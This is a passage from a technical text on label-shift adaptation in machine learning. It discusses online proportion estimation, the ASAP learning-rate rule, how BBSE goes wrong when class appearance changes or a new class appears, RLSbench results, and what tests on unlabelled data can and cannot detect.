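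More generally, let $V$ be the total change in the proportions over $T$ steps. With a window of $B$ steps and a steady drift, the squared sampling error is of order $1/B$ and the squared error from lag is of order $(BV/T)^2$. Balancing the two gives a window of order $(T/V)^{2/3}$ and a squared error of order $(V/T)^{2/3}$ per step. The error is therefore small when drift is slow, but if the proportions change completely at every step, past data are useless. The incremental estimator of Zhang and colleagues does not address this trade-off, because it processes a single batch in order of confidence rather than time.

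Many online methods update the classifier's parameters instead of correcting its outputs. They use BBSE to estimate the current proportions, weight the average loss of each class on the original labelled data accordingly, and take a gradient step. The size of the step has a similar trade-off to the length of the window. Park, Joe and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, set it from the change in the classifier's outputs. If $b_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities at step $t$, the learning rate is

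$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \left(1 - \frac{b_{t-1}\cdot b_t}{\|b_{t-1}\|\,\|b_t\|}\right)(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})$$

The term in brackets is the cosine distance between successive outputs, which is zero if they are proportional. If the average prediction for two classes moves from 50:50 to 90:10, the distance is 0.22. With limits of 0.000005 and 0.0001, the learning rate is then about 0.000026. Using this distance makes sense only for averages over batches, because confident predictions for two single inputs of different classes are far apart even when the class proportions are constant.

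ASAP's learning rate depends on how much successive batches differ, not on how wrong the classifier currently is. If the class proportions jump suddenly and then stay constant, ASAP takes one large step. The next two batches are similar, so the learning rate falls back towards its minimum, even if the classifier is still far from adapted.

Park and colleagues tested four patterns of change between equal class proportions and a target with only one randomly chosen class. The table shows average accuracy for a steady change and for sudden switches back and forth. ATLAS is an earlier method that runs several learning rates in parallel.

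| Dataset | Steady change, ATLAS | Steady change, ASAP | Sudden switches, ATLAS | Sudden switches, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.7% | 72.4% | 57.5% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.7% | 77.4% | 61.3% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 88.8% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| MNIST | 98.8% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 99.2% |

ASAP had the highest accuracy of the six methods in all 16 combinations of dataset and pattern, and it was also the fastest. On CIFAR-10, it took 1.12 seconds, compared with 3.29 for ATLAS.

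These results don't show that ASAP makes good use of the changing proportions. With sudden switches, all inputs come from a single class half of the time, and correction with the true proportions would then always be right. If the original CIFAR-10 network was right about 77% of the time on balanced data, this correction would average about 88%. ASAP's accuracy hardly depended on the pattern of change, as one would also expect of an unadapted network. The published comparison doesn't include one. Several competing methods scored below 90% on MNIST, where ordinary networks are right about 99% of the time, so part of ASAP's advantage may be that its small steps do less damage. A useful comparison would leave the network unchanged and apply posterior correction with a moving average of BBSE estimates.

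### When the classes themselves change

All the weight estimators in the earlier sections assume that any change in the inputs is due to changed class proportions. If $p(x|y)$ has changed as well, they still produce weights, but those weights may be wrong even when a large sample makes them look precise.

Suppose again that half of the source patients are ill and that the classifier flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. In the target, 10% are ill, but a new scanner makes healthy tissue look more suspicious, so the classifier flags 30% of healthy patients. It flags 36% of patients in total. BBSE still uses the source false-positive rate of 20% and estimates the prevalence as (0.36 − 0.20)/0.70, or 22.9%. With 50,000 patients, the standard error from the target sample is only 0.3 percentage points.

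Comparing BBSE with maximum likelihood does not reveal the problem. If the classifier gives calibrated source probabilities of 82% to flagged patients and 11% to the others, maximum likelihood also estimates that 22.9% of patients are ill, because both methods rely on the same wrong assumption. The correction then gives flagged patients a 57% probability of illness, when the true probability is 25%. Even the true class weights would give 33%, because a flag is now weaker evidence of illness.

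A new class causes a similar error. Suppose 10% of target patients have the original disease, 70% are healthy and 20% have a disease that was absent from the source data. If the classifier flags 70% of the patients with the new disease, it flags 37% of all patients, and BBSE estimates the prevalence of the original disease as 24% instead of 10%. BBSE counts each patient with the new disease as about 0.71 of an ill patient and 0.29 of a healthy one. No class weights can fix this, because the corrected probabilities of the two old classes must sum to one even for patients who belong to neither.

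In practice, class proportions and the appearance of the classes often change together. *RLSbench*, the 2023 benchmark by Garg and colleagues, calls this *relaxed label shift*. The benchmark contains more than 500 pairs of source and target distributions of images, text and tables. The appearance of each class differs between source and target, and the benchmark varies the target's class proportions. Garg and colleagues used it to test 13 domain adaptation methods, which train a network on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together.

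Many of these methods failed when the class proportions changed. One common approach trains the network to produce the same distribution of internal features for source and target. If the source images are half cats and half dogs but 90% of the target images show dogs, the two distributions can match only if the network gives many dogs the features of cats, so aligning them more closely leads to more mistakes.

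Garg and colleagues added two steps to the existing methods. During training, they balanced the classes in each pass through the data, using predicted classes for the unlabelled target images. After training, they estimated the target proportions and corrected the classifier's outputs. These steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions had changed a lot, and made less than half a point of difference when they had not changed. Posterior correction can therefore help even if label shift holds only approximately, but training has to deal with the change in appearance.

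In later work on tabular data, Lee and colleagues also tested DistPFN-T on two real shifts, where $p(x|y)$ probably changed too. Accuracy rose only from 58.9% to 60.0% for diabetes and from 79.5% to 79.9% for income, much less than under their strongest simulated shift. *Prior-Free Tabular Test-Time Adaptation* (He and Shi, 2026) combines the two kinds of adaptation. Its method aligns the features and estimates the class proportions of both source and target, so it doesn't need to know the training proportions.

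### What tests on unlabelled data can detect

Unlabelled target inputs can sometimes disprove label shift. Suppose a classifier sorts patients into three levels of risk, with these frequencies:

| Risk level | Ill | Healthy, source | Healthy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 60% |

If label shift holds, 20% of target patients must be in the middle level, whatever the prevalence. If 35% of a large target sample were in that level, this would be strong evidence that something other than the class proportions had changed. One possible cause is a new disease for which most patients fall in the middle level.

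But the test does not detect the change in the last column. If 10% of the target patients are ill and the rest follow that column, 25% of all patients are high risk, 20% middle and 55% low. A prevalence of 25% with the old classes unchanged would give exactly the same frequencies, so no test based on these risk levels can distinguish the two explanations, however many patients there are. A test on the full inputs might, if the healthy patients changed in a way that no mixture of the old classes could match. For images, such a test may need a lot of data.

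The likelihood-ratio test assumes label shift, so it can't test that assumption. With the new scanner, it would give a highly significant result even if the prevalence had stayed at 50%, because the classifier would flag 60% of patients instead of 55%. A significant result therefore shows that the outputs have changed, but not why.

No method can detect a change in the posterior $p(y|x)$ from unlabelled data if the distribution of $x$ stays the same. This could happen if doctors adopted a broader definition of a disease, so that 15% of the same patients counted as ill instead of 10%. A review of a study on TabPFN, reproduced in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), states the same limit. The study looked for shifts that reduce accuracy while trying to ignore harmless ones. Tests that used TabPFN's internal workings were no better at detecting changes in $p(x)$ than tests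 that work with any model. A test based only on the model's predictions beat two existing methods, Detectron and D3M.

A small random sample of labelled target cases can reveal much of what unlabelled data cannot. In the example with three risk levels, the estimated prevalence is 25% but the true prevalence is 10%. Among 100 labelled patients, about ten would be ill. If the estimate were right, the chance of finding ten or fewer ill patients would be below one in a thousand. The same labels give a first indication of which class has changed. About 18 of the 90 healthy patients would be in the high-risk level, twice as many as expected from the source data.
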